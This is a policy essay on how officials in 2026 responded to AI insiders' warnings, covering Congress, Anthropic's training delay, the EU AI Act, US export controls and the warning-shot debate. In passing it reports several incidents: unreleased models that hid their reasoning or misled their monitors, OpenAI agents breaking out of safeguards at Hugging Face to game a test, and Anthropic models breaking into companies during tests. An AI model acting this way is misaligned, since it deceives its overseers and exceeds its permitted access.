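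In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't show that most of these voters were worried about losing control of AI. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that many cared about what companies were building near their homes. An AP-NORC poll that autumn found that most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but voters were already sceptical of AI when California passed SB 53 in 2025. Only answers to the same poll question from before and after July could show whether the breach or the warnings changed many minds.

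On 24 November Axios reported that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their most powerful models could not be released safely. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. According to International Business Times UK's retelling, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem had a technical solution, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

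These claims are closer to evidence than Coxon's forecast, because an outside evaluator could repeat the tests. But the sources were anonymous, and the public didn't get the results. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold models back even at a cost, but also that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

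Several senators responded within two days. Mark Kelly wanted independent examiners inside the companies, and Bernie Sanders wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development, according to Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*. Sanders had announced a bill on 3 September to do that, before Coxon resigned, so the report added support for a demand he had already made. Brian Schatz said it was indefensible to wait until the next year. In the following week, however, the senators took no action beyond making statements.

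### Anthropic delays a model

On 30 November, six days after the Axios report, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment work. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, he wrote that the delay was not prompted by a security incident or a credible concern about one.

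If that is right, this was a rare case of a frontier company postponing a training run without an incident to prompt it. OpenAI's pause in September came after a model had again escaped its safeguards. Amodei counts as an insider by the definition used here, and like Paul Berg and his colleagues in 1974, he was worried about work he could postpone himself. But Berg's group persuaded every laboratory in the field to wait, while Amodei delayed one model at his own company.

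His explanation is also hard to test. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies during badly configured tests. A summer of incidents may have made the company more cautious, even if no single incident caused the delay. Staff pressure may have mattered too. The delay began in November, so Anthropic may have decided on it before the Axios report, but the employees quoted in the report had presumably been arguing inside the company for some time.

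Amodei called six weeks substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. At that rate, six weeks would bring about as much progress as twelve weeks had the year before. Investors didn't seem to mind, as Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. The company had first sold shares to the public on 19 November.

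Amodei also said that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. He proposed that federal law require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier, and that states be free to set stricter rules. The waiting period shows that a company can slow down by choice, but no official required it, and Anthropic alone decides when it ends.

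### Other explanations for the official response

Politicians mentioned incidents most often when they explained why Congress should act. In mid-September Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill to evaluate AI systems. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) quotes their letter, which said that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the danger. The sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act, announced the day after Coxon resigned, also cited Hugging Face. Trahan mentioned resignations as well as escaped models. Solender, however, thought the warnings had revived existing bills. Incidents and warnings could both have contributed, because an incident gives lawmakers something definite to cite and a resignation can bring it back into the news weeks later.

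Chief executives probably influenced the details of proposals more than their employees did. After Amodei's September essay, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed that development should slow down, and AI-related shares fell around the world. Anthropic also gave a few congressional offices a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, according to the company's head of federal affairs, whom thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and thezvi thought it far too weak to justify that. Senate negotiators discussed both court-ordered blocks and overriding state laws in September, though they may have reached these ideas independently. In October three Democratic senators introduced another AI security bill. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations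 Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) linked the growing effort in Congress to executives' warnings and anxious voters, but did not mention staff.

Rising capability could be behind all of these explanations. More capable agents are better at escaping from tests, more worrying to the people who build them and more interesting to officials. The AI commentator Andrew Curran said that attitudes among people he knew at the companies began to change in June, as internal models became more persistent. That is only his impression, but the White House acted on new models in the same month. If capability caused both the alarm and the official response, the two would have risen together even if officials had ignored insiders.

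One way to look for an effect of the warnings themselves is to follow the later history of the FRONTIER Act. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors, up from five in July. That month Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. According to the November roundup by Lau and colleagues, her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would require companies to report more incidents. It would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

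The breach is a natural reason to want more incident reports, but it doesn't explain the rules on self-improvement, since the agents at Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, not build new models. Coxon and Hubinger had both warned about self-improving systems, as had OpenAI when it called for mandatory national rules the day after Coxon resigned. Amodei proposed limits on self-improvement in November. Any of them may have influenced Trahan. If Congress passes her version, the self-improvement rules would be the best evidence from these months that insiders changed what a federal law contains.

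## Arguments that AI will follow the earlier pattern or depart from it

Neither the insiders' warnings nor the Hugging Face breach had led Congress to pass a law on frontier AI by December 2026. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former technology executive, had predicted this in September. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," he said in the Associated Press article *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*. The article's two examples of fast action in Washington, the 2008 bank rescue and the hunt for a COVID-19 vaccine, came after the damage had begun. Others think AI could depart from this pattern because of who is giving the warnings or because smaller accidents may come first.

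### Forecasts and costs

Regulators acted early at Zimmer, Millstone and Theranos when insiders reported violations that an inspector could check. Most AI insiders predict what future models will do, which no inspection can confirm. If officials act early only on what they can check, they will leave frontier AI alone until something goes wrong. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a related complaint in the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), saying that talk of existential risk draws attention away from existing dangers, such as the use of AI to kill people in war.

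Insiders can answer this by changing what they report, and new rules give them more that they can document. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. As Kodama and Chen explain, it calls for outside evaluators to test each new frontier model and recommends giving them at least twenty business days. An employee who can show that the evaluators got five days has evidence much like the operators' logs at Millstone. That evidence would show that the company had skimped on a precaution, but not that the model was dangerous.

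A harder argument to answer is that stopping is expensive now, the harm is uncertain, and voters seldom reward prevention. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a version of this argument in September, when Democrats asked him to keep the House in session until it passed AI safeguards. He replied that if Congress raced to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*.

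But most of the proposals ask for less than a halt. Carson (2026), in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, asked Congress to make companies report serious incidents, keep the logs and admit independent auditors. These duties cost little compared with a halt. Cost can explain why officials rarely order a company to stop, but it explains less well why Congress has not even required incident reports.

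### Who could halt a model on an insider's evidence

An official who believes a warning still needs the power to act on it. OSHA could do nothing about the Titan's hull, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could keep Millstone shut. If nobody has that kind of power over AI, even a convincing insider's warning will lead only to a letter or a hearing.

The European Commission has the broadest power. The EU's AI Act puts safety duties on any company that has used 10²⁵ calculations to train a model it offers in Europe, unless the Commission's AI Office grants a waiver. That threshold is a tenth of California's. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Staff can report dangers through the AI Office's online tool, and those whose contracts fall under EU law now have enforceable protection against retaliation.

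Articles 91 to 93 of the act allow the Commission to demand documents, evaluate a model, and then ask the company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company refuses such a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion would risk a fine of up to $600 million, far more than under California's law. The Commission can act before a model has hurt anyone, so an insider's report could in principle start the process.

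This power mainly concerns models on the European market. The act's definition excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before release. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a prototype OpenAI never meant to release, so there would have been no model on the market to recall.

The United States has no such law, but in June 2026 federal officials used export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive, to similar effect. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter did not detail its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration that found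 a few minor software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. To ensure it complied, the company disabled both models for every customer. Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

US officials in effect took two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market over a reported weakness, which is strong evidence against the idea that governments always wait for a disaster. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. But CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that it did not require a general shutdown. A company that could check its customers' nationality might have kept serving Americans, and its American staff could have kept training new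 models. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it, so outsiders can't tell whether an insider supplied the evidence.

| | What officials can do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| **European Commission** | Ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it for refusing | Models that a company uses only for research before release |
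| **US Commerce Department** | Bar foreign nationals from using a model | Use and training by Americans |
| **California's attorney general, under SB 53** | Seek fines of up to $1 million per violation | No power to hold back a model |

Two federal proposals would go further. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a dangerous model. Anthropic's draft bill would have the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington to order the suspension, and would bar other agencies from suspending models, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Independent evaluators, whom the company could pay, would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk. The draft could leave officials with less power than they used in June, when they acted without a judge, depending on how courts read it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute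 for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### What "50 deaths or $1 billion" means

Both SB 53 and Anthropic's draft refer to 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage. Some press accounts could suggest that this many people must be hurt before anyone may act. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* gave California's definition of catastrophic risk as "serious injury to more than 50 people" or $1 billion in damages. Curi (2026) wrote in *Washington's message to AI execs* that Anthropic's draft defined a catastrophic incident as one causing 50 or more deaths.

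SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute materially to harm on that scale in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a biological attack or a model evading its developer's control. The numbers set how severe the possible harm must be. Anthropic's draft likewise makes the power to block a model depend on a risk of such harm, according to CNA.

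Suppose a test shows that an unreleased model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Even though nobody has been hurt, the company must deal with that danger under its published safety framework, and the law protects a member of its risk staff who reports it to the attorney general. The law's incident-reporting rules don't require 50 victims either.

The threshold still excludes a model that seems likely to kill thirty people, and SB 53 doesn't specify how probable a "material" risk has to be. But an insider might have more trouble with the word "imminent", which appears in both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act. Test results can show that a model is able to help someone make a weapon, but rarely that somebody is about to use it that way.

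### Does repeated alarm wear out its audience?

People who hear many alarms and see no disaster may stop listening, and AI companies and their staff have raised many alarms. By October 2026 some of the people hearing them were annoyed. Curi reported that lawmakers and White House advisers now saw the leaders of AI companies as a political liability. Senator John Curtis, a Republican, said they were "tripping over their own shoelaces" while trying to sell AI to the public. Another Republican, Bernie Moreno, complained to Dario Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, said billionaires could not be trusted to keep people safe.

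These complaints are weaker evidence of fatigue than they first appear. They were about chief executives, not researchers who resign or write memos. None of the three politicians said he had stopped believing the warnings because earlier ones had proved false. Khanna was arguing for more government control. Administration officials were also angry that Anthropic had told them too little. When Amodei met President Trump in late September, he did not mention that the company's models had been involved in incidents affecting government websites. Officials learned of the incidents on 8 October. Anthropic said it had briefed them once its reviews were complete.

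A month after Curi's article, Mills reported the reactions of several Democratic senators. Their reactions show that at least some politicians were still listening, though the Democrats had just won an election in which AI was an issue.

Warning fatigue could still grow. A company that issues a warning with every new model gives officials little help in telling the models apart. Jacob Coxon's prediction also runs to the end of the decade, so for several years nobody will be able to show that it was a false alarm, but each quiet year may make it easier to dismiss.

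### Executives among the warners

Thiokol's engineers failed to stop the Challenger launch because their executives overruled them. Some AI chief executives, by contrast, voice much the same worries as their staff. Carson argues that this agreement makes it increasingly hard to claim that regulation can wait. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published an essay calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*, they wrote that even a perfectly aligned system might be "beyond our control".

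One objection to the comparison is that AI executives can act on their own warnings. If they keep building the technology they warn about, people will wonder whether they believe what they say. The Associated Press noted in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares and might gain from looking cautious and from shaping the rules. Executives can reply that a company that stops alone will fall behind. OpenAI's representatives said they had talked to Anthropic and Google about pausing, and one House bill would waive antitrust law so that companies could work together on safety.

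That reply is reasonable, and it also explains why executives' support may not end the earlier pattern. They are asking for a government to bind all of them at once, which leaves the decision to politicians who must be persuaded by evidence the companies hold. Politicians can also dismiss an executive's warning as marketing more easily than a warning from an employee who gives up valuable shares to speak.

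### Danger shown in a test

Engineers who thought the space shuttle's seals were bad could not safely stage a disaster to prove it, but an AI company can put a model in a simulated situation, watch it do something dangerous and repeat the test for a sceptic. If officials accept such results, a disaster is no longer the only convincing proof. A demonstration apparently helped to prompt the June export order, which fits this argument.

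Clear test results don't always change decisions, however. Thiokol's own bench test showed that a cold O-ring failed to spring back for ten minutes, and the shuttle flew anyway. In AI, people often dispute what a result means. Elmore, in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, recalls that safety researchers used to agree that catching a model in strategic deception would be a reason to shut everything down. An Anthropic experiment then found behaviour of this kind. By her account, experts argued about whether it was what they had meant, and the public got used to chatbots lying. Elmore founded PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt, so she reads the result as more alarming than many researchers would. But tests will persuade officials more easily if people agree beforehand what action each result should lead to.

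### The warning-shot debate

A "warning shot" is a limited incident that shows people a larger danger while they can still do something about it. Many people who worry about AI have hoped for one, reasoning that AI will cause small disasters before a large one and that the small ones will make governments act.

Some people saw the Hugging Face breach as the event they had been waiting for. Theo Bearman, a policy researcher who used to work on AI regulation for the British government, called it "a quintessential warning shot", Common Dreams reported. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected the same week to calling the agents "rogue". In her view, they had pursued a badly specified goal, using tools people had given them on a task people had set. Both descriptions fit the known facts, but Bearman's suggests a need for new laws on frontier models, while Khlaaf's suggests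 that OpenAI ran a careless test.

Elmore expects such confusion after most incidents. She imagines an AI system that runs intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, the public has lost interest. In Birkland's terms, this would be a disaster without a focusing event, because people would not learn of the harm and its cause at the same time. Elmore thinks a warning shot works only on people who already know what such an event would mean, can recognise it quickly and see what to do next. Insiders could therefore play an important role, because their earlier warnings could point investigators to the cause.

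Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, doubts that governments would respond well even to a clear incident. In early 2021 he urged people to work on preventing pandemics as practice for AI, but he judged that the effort had achieved "approximately nothing". COVID-19 had killed millions, and only a few researchers had a stake in gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. If governments could not agree to ban it even then, he argued, they would hardly restrain AI, where far more money is at stake.

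Several readers replied that COVID-19 is only one case, and that governments responded strongly to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They added that governments acted on the Y2K software bug and on loose Soviet nuclear weapons, which the American Nunn-Lugar programme helped to secure, before any disaster occurred. Another reader, defending Soares, answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these. Y2K seems a poor comparison, since companies wanted their software to work and everybody knew the deadline. But Soares's own example has weakened since he wrote, because President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in May 2025. This suggests that a warning shot can take years to have an effect.

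A useful incident might also come too late. One contributor to *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* thinks catching a model plainly trying to escape would be convincing enough, because only misalignment would explain it. The contributor concedes that a model able to do this might already have caused a catastrophe some other way, and that nobody may catch it trying to escape. OpenAI's agents did not meet this standard, because they broke out to get a better score on a test.

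An incident can also push governments to speed up AI development. Ricky Ho, a fund manager quoted by Common Dreams, noted that the breach came days after a Chinese company released a strong new model and expected the debate to turn to how America could keep its lead.

After the breach, OpenAI tightened its monitoring and paused some work, while Congress wrote letters and drafted bills. The incident had more effect inside the company than in government, which matches neither the hopes for warning shots nor Soares's pessimism. People who believe in warning shots can argue that a deadlier one would have produced a law, and they may be right. But unless they say in advance how large an incident has to be, they can explain away every failure by saying the incident was too small.

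### Acting before an irreversible disaster

Everything so far concerns what governments will do. A separate argument concerns what they should do, and it runs roughly as follows:

- Some AI disasters might be irreversible, because people could not regain control of the system or too few would survive.
- Officials can learn from a disaster only if they are still able to change things afterwards.
- A policy of waiting for the first disaster therefore gives no protection against one of this kind.
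- So officials should act on weaker evidence than a disaster would provide.

After an ordinary accident, people can still prevent similar ones. If forty plants have corroded chlorine tanks and no one acts until one bursts, one town suffers a terrible accident, but inspectors can then empty the tanks at the other thirty-nine. After an irreversible disaster, such as human extinction, people would have no chance to apply what they learned. Carson comes close to this argument when he says Congress should not wait for an AI system to cause real-world harm, though his case doesn't rely on extinction.

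Whether governments will wait for a disaster before acting on AI is easily confused with whether they should. Governments may wait even if waiting would be unacceptable, and their having usually waited in the past doesn't make it a sensible policy for AI. Someone can consistently believe, as Soares seems to, that early action is essential and that governments probably won't take it.

The argument's main weakness is that it could justify stopping almost anything for which someone can imagine a terrible outcome. It includes no threshold for how likely the disaster must be, and insiders disagree widely about that likelihood. A halt would also delay medical advances and might give a less careful country the lead. One sensible response is to prefer measures that officials can undo if the warning proves wrong. The June suspension lasted 18 days. Amodei has proposed that Congress make companies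 wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to train its successors. Irreversibility is a good reason to accept delays like these on fairly weak evidence, but a weaker reason for a permanent ban, which might also be hard to reverse.
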